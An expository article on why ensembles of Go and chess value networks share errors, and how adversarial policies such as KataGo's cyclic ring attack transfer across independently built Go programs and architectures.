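# Correlated errors and adversarial transfer in ensembles of value networks

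## Value networks, ensembles and shared errors

A value network is a neural network that takes a game position as input and estimates the game's expected result as a single number. On the usual scale, +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss for the player to move, so an output of 0.8 means a probable win. Many of the strongest Go and chess programs combine a value network with a search through possible continuations. The search can't play every line out to the end, so it uses the network's estimates for the positions where it stops.

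An ensemble is a group of models, called members, used together to estimate the same quantity. Averaging the outputs of several value networks can cancel some of their individual mistakes, and a wide spread between the outputs can indicate that the estimate is unreliable. Both benefits depend on the members making different mistakes. If every member overrates a position by the same amount, the average is as wrong as each of them and the spread is zero. The part of the mistake that the members have in common is called the shared error. Shared errors can also help attackers, because a position that one network misjudges may also fool a second network that the attacker has never had access to.

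### From self-play to a move

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on balanced game-playing, still describes AlphaZero's design as a dominant template for games in which both players see the whole position.

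AlphaZero's network outputs a value v and a prior probability for each legal move, which is a first guess at how good the move is. Training starts from random parameters. The program plays games against itself, the rules determine each game's result z, and every position becomes a training example labeled with z. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error (z − v)² and to bring the priors closer to the move probabilities produced by the search. The updated network plays the next games. The chess training run used 44 million games.

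This procedure teaches the network only about positions that self-play reaches. Labels are also scarcer than the number of positions suggests, because a long game yields hundreds of positions but only one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies this scarcity as a cause of slow value training.

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of future positions one visit at a time. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the program stores the number of visits N, the average value Q of the positions found beyond that move, and the prior P. A visit starts at the present position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

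Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

until it arrives at a position outside the tree. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. After a fixed budget (800 visits per move in AlphaZero's training) the visit counts determine the choice, and in match play the program simply makes the most visited move.

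Older chess engines use minimax, which assumes best play by both sides and passes a single evaluation up to the current position. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits neural networks better because errors across a large subtree "tend to cancel out", while minimax passes up the largest error. But errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If every Go position after a certain move contains the same group of stones that the network wrongly counts as safe, each visit adds the same error and averaging doesn't remove it.

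A single bad estimate can also misdirect the search's visits. Underrating a move is harder to correct than overrating it, because an overrated move attracts visits that may find the refutation, while a low first evaluation leaves an underrated move with few visits. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) gives a worst-case result for an infinite binary tree with uninformative priors and one stray reward α (between 0 and 1) just below the root. If plain breadth-first search reaches the target in T steps, an AlphaZero-style search needs at least on the order of (αT)² steps.

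In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an opponent to beat their own AlphaZero-style Go program. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full and a pass by the program would lose. The program's prior for passing was very low, so its search had hardly included the move before then. When it did, the value network rated passing 1.0, a certain win on that experiment's 0-to-1 scale. In one instance, further search lowered the value to 0.23, but passing had already gathered so many visits that the program passed anyway and lost. The loss depends on computer scoring, since human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. Timbers and colleagues guess that self-play had produced such boards only at the very start, and that the network had since lost what it learned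 from them.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, tested AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where a computer can list every legal position with its true value. The program played optimally, but its value network was wrong on many positions, and in some it confidently predicted a loss where the true value was a win. The errors were largest on positions that training had visited rarely or never. Search masked these errors during play, so a good match record is weak evidence that the value network is accurate on unusual positions.

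### What an ensemble adds

The standard method, the deep ensemble, trains the same architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual case for it. The members' average tends to be more accurate than a typical member. Their disagreement, usually measured as the variance or standard deviation of their outputs, should also rise on out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data). The intuition is that training pulls all members towards the same answers on familiar inputs and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. On this view, disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. A cautious program can act on it by using a lower confidence bound, the members' mean minus some multiple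 of their standard deviation.

For squared error there is an exact relation between the two benefits. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate it from work by Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994:

(error of the average)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of the members around their average

On every input, the squared error of the ensemble's average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. The average therefore does at least as well as the members do on the whole, but the gain can be very small. If three members rate a lost position, whose true value is −1, at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, their mean squared error is about 3.617, the variance is about 0.007, and the squared error of their average is 3.61. Averaging has removed almost none of the error, and the small variance could be mistaken for confidence.

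The variance term does not include the true value, so a program can compute disagreement in the middle of a game without knowing who is winning. For the same reason, disagreement can't reveal an error that all members share. Wood and colleagues stress that diversity trades off against the quality of the individual members, so making an ensemble more diverse can make it worse.

### The error of an average

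Suppose K members each evaluate a position drawn at random from some set. Let each member's error (estimate minus true value) have mean b and variance s², and let any two members' errors have correlation r. The correlation measures how strongly the two errors rise and fall together across positions. It is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect increasing linear relation.

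The average of K errors still has mean b. For its variance, square the sum of the K deviations from b. The result has K terms of size s² and K(K − 1) cross terms, each with expected size r·s². Dividing by K² gives

variance of the average error = [K·s² + K(K − 1)·r·s²] / K² = s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

and the mean squared error of the ensemble is therefore

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

*DICE* (2021), a paper on making ensembles diverse, gives Ueda and Nakano's general decomposition of ensemble error into bias, variance and covariance, all of which can differ from member to member.

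Only the term (1 − r)/K shrinks as the ensemble grows. With r = 0.6 and ten members, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64, so the variance is 0.64 s², compared with 0.1 s² for ten independent members. About 1.56 independent members would achieve the same reduction. Adding more members cannot bring the variance below 0.6 s², and it does not reduce the bias b.

The spread between members follows from a similar calculation. The sample variance of K outputs equals half the average squared difference between pairs of members. In each difference the true value and the bias b cancel. What remains has expected square s² + s² − 2r·s², so

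expected sample variance between members = s²(1 − r)

The shared part of the error, b² + r·s², has dropped out completely. For ten members the two formulas give:

| Error correlation r | Variance of the average error | Independent members with the same effect | Expected variance between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 s² | 10 | 1.0 s² |
| 0.3 | 0.37 s² | 2.7 | 0.7 s² |
| 0.6 | 0.64 s² | 1.56 | 0.4 s² |
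| 0.9 | 0.91 s² | 1.1 | 0.1 s² |

The last column falls as the second rises, which is the opposite of what a warning signal should do. At r = 0, the standard deviation between members is about three times the typical error of the average, so a bound that uses it is cautious. At r = 0.9, it is about a third of the typical error, even before counting any bias. A designer who knew r could multiply the standard deviation by a factor to correct it, but measuring r requires positions with known values, and the factor would be right only for similar positions.

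### Why separately trained members fail on the same positions

In a deep ensemble, r can be far from zero even though the members exchange no information during training. The explanation comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent development doesn't produce independent failures.

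Their argument carries over to networks directly. Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen member fails on input x. For networks, that is the fraction of all possible random seeds whose network gets x wrong. Two members with separately drawn seeds both fail on x with probability q(x)². Now let x vary. The chance that both fail on a randomly drawn input is the average of q(x)² over inputs, and by the definition of variance

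E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

The first term is the joint failure rate expected if failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Neither coin influences the other, but both are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26, above the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

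With game positions, difficulty can vary much more. Suppose q is 0.9 on 1% of positions and 0.001 on the rest. A member then fails on about 1% of all positions, and independence would predict a joint failure by two members about once in 10,000. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.0081, which is 81 times as high. Given that one member has failed, another fails with probability 0.81. Voting hardly helps, since a single member fails on 0.999% of positions and a majority of three on 0.972%. Adding more members makes the vote worse, because a wrong majority on the hard 1% becomes more likely. A majority of five fails on 0.991% of positions, and with nine or more members the vote is very slightly worse than a single member.

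Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which no input makes more than a tenth of the versions fail. Redundancy helps a great deal in this case, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. With an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, five independent versions would be enough to get below one in a billion, whereas their model requires seventeen. They had no data on real programs, so they had to assume the distribution of q.

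Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, varying only the random seed. This comes close to measuring q(x) directly. The average network was wrong on only about 5.6% of the test images, but 63.8% of the networks misclassified one image and 39.3% misclassified another.

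The paper's best-known finding is that such networks make approximately "independent errors", which sounds like the opposite of what Eckhardt and Lee predict. It refers to something else. Jordan found that whether a network gets one image wrong says almost nothing about whether the same network gets a different image wrong. Two networks facing the same image are another matter, and the published figures are enough to work out how they behave. Under Jordan's model, accuracy on the 10,000 test images should vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145%, which fixes the average of q(1 − q) at about 0.021. Subtracting that from 0.056 leaves E[q²] at about 0.035. So two networks trained with different seeds are both wrong on roughly 3.5% of images, some eleven times the 0.3% that independence predicts. The implied correlation between their failures is 0.6, the same as in the ten-member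 example above. (These figures count any two wrong answers as a joint failure, even if the networks choose different wrong classes.)

The same reasoning explains r for value networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Let m(x) be the average error over all seeds on position x. The covariance between two members' errors across positions equals the variance of m(x), so r is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the position, and the rest comes from the seed. Averaging over more seeds reduces the variance from the seed toward zero. Reducing the variance from the position requires changing something the members have in common, such as their data, training targets or architecture.

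### Attacks and transfer

So far the positions have come from a fixed source, such as ordinary games. An adversary changes the source.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. In a board game, the attacker usually can't edit the board and has to use legal moves to reach a position that the model misjudges. An adversarial policy is a player trained to reach such positions against one particular opponent, the victim. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such players against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker could query the victim's network on any position but had no access to its weights. In the games the attacker won, KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before it lost a large group of stones.

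An attack transfers if it also succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for. Transfer is zero-shot if the attacker does no further training against the new target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, for example to defeat a whole ensemble instead of a single member.

The formulas above average over a distribution of inputs, so they can hide rare positions where the members often fail together. Suppose q is 0.01 on nearly all positions and 0.9 on one position in 100,000. Averaged over all positions, the members look almost independent. Their failures have a correlation of 0.0008, and two members fail together only about 8% more often than independence predicts. A test set of a million positions would contain about ten of the dangerous ones. But if an opponent can steer every game into these positions, each member is wrong 90% of the time, and a majority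 vote of three is wrong 97% of the time.

Measuring the correlation on the attacked positions also wouldn't show whether an ensemble is safe from this opponent. Within the dangerous region q is constant, so by Eckhardt and Lee's theorem members fail independently there. The correlation is zero, but two members still fail together 81% of the time. To resist this opponent, an ensemble needs a low q on the worst positions the opponent can reach, which no average over ordinary games measures. Disagreement among members gives little warning, since about nine in ten return the same wrong verdict.

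Whether an attack on one member transfers to the others depends on which of that member's mistakes it exploits. Some mistakes are specific to one training seed, and on those positions the other members are mostly right and can outvote or flag the bad estimate. An attacker trained against one network has no particular reason to avoid these positions, so an ensemble may well stop the attack. An adaptive attacker trained against the ensemble's average gets no reward from seed-specific mistakes, so its training favours positions where most members are wrong in the same direction. A new value network trained the same way as the members is also most likely to fail on those positions.

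## One attack that beats several Go programs

The members of a deep ensemble have nearly everything in common, so it is not very surprising that they also share mistakes. Go allows a harder test because several teams have separately built very strong programs, each with its own code, network and training games. An attack made for one program can be tried on the others. The three programs that matter most here are KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They are open-source, follow AlphaZero's recipe of self-play and tree search, and play better than any human when given enough search.

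### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only against KataGo. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from positions where it was its own turn to move, whereas a program in ordinary self-play learns from both players' positions.

The adversary also used a modified tree search. An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent picks moves the way the program itself does. When the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it instead sampled a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. At its own turns it used its own network, which had 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40. This method models KataGo as a player that never looks ahead, so it underestimates a KataGo that does. A more faithful version runs a full KataGo search at every such position, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's visit budget.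 The main results use the simpler version, with 600 visits per move.

An adversary that loses every game learns very little, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. It began with random parameters against an early, weak network that played without search. When it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. Once it could beat the strongest network, they raised that network's search budget, eventually to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took an estimated 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, though the estimate probably understates KataGo's total. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

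This was the second attack by Wang and colleagues. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so they added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside territory that is already safe. They then trained a new adversary from scratch against the protected program, and it learned a quite different strategy.

### The ring of stones

In Go, adjacent stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties. A cyclic group connects back to itself, forming a ring around some of the opponent's stones.

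One game that Wang and colleagues analyze shows how the adversary uses such a ring. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group that any strong player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly encircled the ring. KataGo could have saved its stones with one simple move at any time until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think a person who had played for a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

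KataGo often remains over 99% confident of winning until one move before the capture. The published curves come from a KataGo that searched 4,096 visits per move, so the error persists even with search. Averaging evaluations across the search tree can't cancel it, because almost every position in the tree contains the same ring.

The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games without the passing rule, so it wasn't exploiting a quirk of that rule. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, when KataGo would need over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a bad Go player. It lost to a novice on the team and settled at about beginner level on a public server.

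More search helps, because a deep enough search reaches the capture and no longer depends on the network's evaluation of the ring. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But those games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained only against modest search. The final adversary set longer traps, with the capture coming an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 for the earlier adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

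David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighboring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the layers have to pass partial counts from stone to stone. This works on a branching group, but on a ring the counts can keep circulating, so that the network adds the same liberties several times and evaluates a doomed group as safe. Wu's best evidence is that editing the position to break the ring removes the error, even if the inner stones remain surrounded.

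Wu also guesses that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, too rarely for a more complicated counting method to be worth learning. Wu puts the chance that this account is broadly right at just over 70%. Convolution is unlikely to be the only cause, since Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used cyclic attacks to beat both a retrained KataGo and a player with a non-convolutional network, and they suspect self-play is the common cause. Whichever account is right, the rarity of these rings matters for ensembles, because another program that learns from its own games will also encounter very few of them and gain just as little from learning to handle them.

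### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues next tested the adversary, without further training, against two programs it had never played. Both used their final networks, Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At that setting, an older, weaker version of ELF OpenGo had beaten several of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the 95% intervals are wide, about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so the results don't show that either program is more vulnerable than the other.

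These win rates suggest that the attack transfers, even though they are far below 97%, because a player of beginner strength would be expected to win practically no games against either program. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the paper's authors pointed out that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would belong in the top 250. The same author reports that the wins came from capturing rings. The project's web page *Transfer* shows two of the wins over Leela Zero, with final margins of 354.5 and 367.5 points. A player gets these margins by owning all 361 points of the board, after the 6.5-point compensation for playing second is subtracted or added.

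The win rates probably understate the weakness. The adversary's search still simulated KataGo, so it planned for replies that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often did not give. Wang and colleagues did not switch the simulated opponent because connecting the other programs would have taken a lot of extra engineering. It is uncertain how much this affected the win rates, and the author quoted above doubted that a correct model would necessarily help.

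A second reason comes from an experienced Go player in the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, the team's summary of its results. In this player's view, the adversary has memorized KataGo's habits. It leaves openings that KataGo happens not to take, and after reaching a won position it often blunders several times before winning. Another program may be no better at detecting the danger and still play a saving move because it ranks nearly equal moves differently.

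To beat an unfamiliar program, the adversary therefore needs a ring to form, the program to misjudge it for long enough, and the capture to succeed. The win rate is the product of these three probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Suppose, hypothetically, that the adversary gets a ring in 25% of its games, the program misjudges 95% of those rings, and the adversary completes the capture on 25% of the misjudged ones. The adversary then wins only about 6% of its games (0.25 × 0.95 × 0.25), so the program looks fairly safe even though its value network misjudges almost every ring.

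The same problem arises when testing an ensemble. Averaging several value networks changes which of two nearly equal moves the search prefers, and that alone may disrupt an existing adversary's line of play. A drop in the adversary's win rate would then be weak evidence that the ensemble judges rings any better. Testing that requires an adaptive attack or a direct evaluation of the dangerous positions.

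### What passes from one program to another

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. According to the project's *Human games* page, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and won 14 of 15 against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server. In the one loss, the capture worked but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat this bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would beat practically anyone.

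JBXKata005 is a version of KataGo, so only the Leela Zero games show transfer to a separately built program. Pelrine's 6 out of 9 can't be compared directly with the adversary's 8 out of 132, because Leela Zero searched less and Pelrine is a far better player who could adapt during the game. Still, Pelrine had no simulation of Leela Zero and needed only the general plan of luring it into forming a ring, surrounding the ring and hiding the threat until it was too late.

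Wang and colleagues report that others have repeated the human attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The project's page *Vision transformer* also lists Golaxy as vulnerable. These reports establish that the weakness is widespread, but they don't include win and loss counts, so they don't show how reliably the attack works on each program.

The adversary's exact sequences of moves transfer poorly because they depend on how one opponent replies. The strategy behind them transfers much better, at least when used by someone who can adjust it. For an ensemble, it matters most whether the wrong evaluation transfers, since members that vote on a position all see the same board, however the game got there. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another separate reproduction of AlphaZero's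 method. All three misjudged the rings massively, as KataGo does. One of the paper's authors mentioned a video in which Golaxy and FineArt make the same mistake, though the team had not yet confirmed it.

These were spot checks on chosen positions, and nobody reports how many positions there were or how far apart the estimates were, so they can't supply an error correlation. But they do test whether different networks make the same mistake, and the human wins support them. An ensemble of the value networks from KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would be diverse by ordinary standards, since its members differ in much more than a random seed. Yet on a board with a doomed ring, all three would probably rate the wrong side as comfortably ahead.

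Wang and colleagues note another common weakness in Go networks, many of which misread ladders even with thousands of visits. In a ladder, one of the first tactics a beginner learns, a group runs diagonally across the board while the opponent threatens to capture it at every step, and the result depends on what lies at the far end. KataGo largely avoids the problem because its programmers wrote a separate ladder reader and feed its findings to the network. An ensemble member with such a reader could well be right about a ladder where the others are wrong, but someone had to know about the weakness before they could fix it. Wang and colleagues learned of the problem with rings only after their adversary had started to win.

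### The passing attack and a network that saw the danger

The first adversary is evidence for the other side. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. The computer rules count dead stones that human players would remove, so KataGo needed to capture enough of them before the game ended. Instead, KataGo passed, the adversary also passed, and KataGo lost. KataGo had trained under these rules more often than any others, and the experimenters had switched off its options for human-style scoring, so it was not simply playing by different rules.

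Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. With the same low-compute simulation of KataGo, its win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. The rule against early passing stopped it completely.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games that KataGo played without search against the adversary. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After KataGo's last move, its value head, the part of the network that estimates the result, always gave it a winning chance above 99.5%, while its true win rate was 1.2%. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was about to lose by 86.3. On the same positions, just before the end of the game, the adversary's own value head had a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's.

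Those figures make sense if they are squared errors in the final score, measured in points. The gap between winning by 134.5 and losing by 86.3 is about 221 points, which is roughly 48,700 when squared. The typical errors are then about 1.8 points for the adversary and 223 for KataGo. Predicting the score to within two points requires reading the board. The adversary's predicted win rate was also nearly perfect (98.6% against an actual 98.8%), but this is weaker evidence, because a network that had learned only that it nearly always wins would do as well.

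A much smaller network of the same general type, trained on different games, avoided the mistake, so not every neural network must make it on these positions. In an ensemble, the two networks would have disagreed by about 220 points, and a single outlying prediction can be enough to signal a problem. If nine members predict +134.5 and one predicts −86.3, the mean is still +112, but the standard deviation is about 70, so a lower confidence bound two standard deviations below the mean is −27. A program relying on the mean would have fallen into the trap, but the negative lower bound would have given it a warning.

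It is much less clear how far this extends to members that simply train on other games. The adversary's games were full of these endings, each with its true result, so the comparison tested it on the kind of position it had specialized in. The comparison did not measure how well it evaluates ordinary positions, and a member that is often wrong there would raise false alarms. The result also does not show that two networks trained on separately generated self-play games would differ in the same way. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo trained on separately generated games, and they agree on rings. The adversary's data were different in kind because they came from games in which an opponent was searching for KataGo's mistakes.

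Even such training may protect only partly against the harder attack. The second adversary played about a million games, many of them centered on rings, and its estimates during play were less confident than KataGo's and changed more gradually. But in four of the ten lost games that Wang and colleagues studied, it could have captured the ring, or was one correct move away, and let KataGo escape. They mainly blame its poor model of an opponent that searches, but add that the adversary may still sometimes misjudge rings itself.

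A third exploit relied on a flaw in the rule against early passing. In some local standoffs, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the right decision is to pass, but the rule can prevent this. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs and consistently beat the protected KataGo. It lost to the unprotected version, although both used the same network. An ensemble of value networks would not have helped, because the rule would have overridden it.

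It is also unclear how many of these weaknesses DeepMind's AlphaZero shares, because the program is not public and Wang and colleagues could not test it. Timbers and colleagues built an opponent that beat their own AlphaZero-style program by exploiting a badly judged pass, which seems related to the passing attack. In the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo thought this exploit was distinct from the ring, judging by the one board Timbers and colleagues had published. Another commenter suggested that Timbers and colleagues might have found the ring too if they had first blocked the easier exploit.

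### Two meaningless moves

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. They looked for additions that made a program misjudge the position or choose a losing move.

The researchers used KataGo, with 800 visits per move, as a referee to decide whether an added stone made no difference. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the referee's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 0.1 compared with a pass. An attack on the value network succeeded if the program's estimate was within 0.15 of the referee's before the change and at least 0.5 away from it afterwards. They attacked the bare networks of four programs, including CGI, on 99 games. The table gives the share of games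 in which they found at least one such position with up to two added stones, and the average number of positions they had to try on the program.

| Program | Value wrong by 0.5 or more | Value wrong by 0.7 or more | Positions tried (0.5 threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 6,152 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 37,533 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 11,108 |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 40 |

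Lan and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the four programs, and they report no test in which stones chosen to fool one program are shown to another. The results show that all four networks have errors of this kind, but not whether they have the same ones. The last column gives some evidence that many are different. CGI was fooled after 40 attempts on average and Leela Zero after more than 37,000, so the positions that fooled CGI can't all have fooled Leela Zero, although a few very hard games may inflate the larger average.

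The method also filters out some shared errors. The referee, a searching KataGo, got every successful example right, with a hint that made it consider the move that was best before the extra stones were added. The method would have discarded any position that fooled both Leela Zero and the referee. A designer therefore can't use the examples to estimate how often KataGo would catch Leela Zero's mistakes in an ensemble, because they include only mistakes that the referee caught.

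Search weakened the attack but did not stop it. Without search, KataGo's network was fooled by two added stones in all 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. With 50 visits per move, KataGo's value estimate was still badly wrong in 58% of the games, and it could be led to a losing move in 68%. Lan and colleagues could not steer a real game into such positions, and Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. Wang and colleagues also point out that the network's input includes recent moves as well as the board, so the added stones make it appear that the network itself has just chosen a pointless move.

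Lan and colleagues noticed that the programs relied heavily on the last move played. To reduce this reliance, they gave KataGo's network the same board with the recent moves in two different orders and averaged the two sets of move probabilities. This makes a small ensemble out of one network, whose members differ only in the order of recent moves in their input. Attacks with one added stone then led to a losing move in 58% of the games, down from 84%. With two added stones, the rate fell only from 100% to 89%.

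## Go networks with a different architecture or training history

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks and learn from games against themselves, and either feature might explain why they all misjudge rings. The cause matters for an ensemble because it is fairly easy to add a member with another architecture but hard to find another way to train a strong Go program. Tseng and colleagues built a strong player without convolution, and in a separate experiment they repeatedly retrained KataGo against its attackers.

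### A player without convolution

David Wu attributes the error to convolution. He suggests that the network counts liberties locally, from stone to stone, and so counts some of them more than once on a ring of stones. If this fully explains the error, a network that can directly relate distant points on the board should do much better.

KataGo's network was never purely local, though. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes adding components that collect information from the whole board within a single layer. These components made the network much stronger, but it evidently still didn't learn to read rings.

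Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, and kept its inputs and output layers. The transformer divides the board into squares of 2×2 points, and in every layer each square can draw information directly from any other. The final network had 16 layers and learned only from games that transformers had played, so it could not have learned weaknesses by imitating a convolutional network.

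This player is weaker than KataGo for the same computation, but still very strong. Tseng and colleagues place its rating just below the highest any human has reached when it uses 32,768 visits per move, and somewhat above that when it uses 65,536. It reached ninth place on the KGS Go server and won two of three games against professionals.

In the game that the transformer lost, it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening chosen by its opponent, the professional Ryan Li. Early versions of KataGo also had trouble with this sequence, until positions from it were added to KataGo's training by hand. The transformer's training did not include those positions. So a different architecture, learning from its own games, seems to have learned a mistake that early KataGo also made and that has nothing to do with rings. This is only one game, but the coincidence should worry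 anyone who relies on architecture for diversity.

The transformer is also vulnerable to attacks that use rings. Tseng and colleagues took the original adversary, which had trained against KataGo, and trained it further against the transformer. This fine-tuned adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. The extra training took nearly three quarters as much computing power as training the transformer had.

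The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This zero-shot result is not directly comparable to the 78% win rate, because the transformer had 128 times less search in this test and the adversary had never trained against it. The attack on KataGo transfers slightly to the transformer without further training, much as it does to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The 78% win rate is evidence that the transformer has a weakness an attacker can exploit after training against it.

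As a control, the team trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary that specialized in attacking the transformer, so the flaw that adversary exploited was not specific to transformers. This result is a little less surprising because the adversary started out as an attack on a convolutional network. Both the transformer and the control became more vulnerable to the original adversary as their play improved. At equal strength, the transformer may be slightly harder to beat.

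The team began with a 4-layer transformer and twice switched to a larger one, which started from random parameters and first learned from its predecessors' games. Each time, vulnerability to the ring attack dropped at the switch, then quickly rose again before the new network had played any games of its own. This is relevant to ensembles because it shows that a network can acquire the weakness from another network's games without inheriting any of its parameters.

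### What remains of the convolution hypothesis

Win rates reflect both how a network plays and how it evaluates positions, so Tseng and colleagues also constructed a ring by hand on an 11×11 board, in a position that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average over ten trials. When one stone was moved so that the ring no longer closed, the transformer's estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which is about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%.

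The transformer's adversary also beats it on 13×13 boards, just above the 12×12 minimum that the original adversary needed to beat KataGo. This is some evidence against the idea that the transformer loses because 16 layers are too few to analyze a large ring. If that were the reason, it should be noticeably safer on small boards, where rings are smaller and stones are closer together. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

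The mistake therefore doesn't require convolution, although convolution might make it easier to learn. A broader version of Wu's idea could still be right, because a network that can use information from the whole board won't necessarily do so. If rings are too rare for KataGo to learn a better rule than its local one, they may also be too rare for a transformer. The 11×11 example is consistent with this explanation, since closing the ring triggers the error, but evaluations alone can't show which rule the network uses.

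Some results suggest that architecture matters somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) introduces a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. In a test on ring positions, the original adversary succeeded 70.44% of the time against a convolutional network and 23.91% of the time against the hybrid. The published version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, also reports that the mean squared error on ring positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07.

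That is a real improvement, but if the values run from −1 to +1, as they usually do, the second figure is no better than the average error of 1 that a network would have if it called every position even. Still, the hybrid is no longer confidently wrong about most rings. This would be useful in an ensemble, because a member with a value near zero lowers an average that the others have pushed towards +1 and widens the spread.

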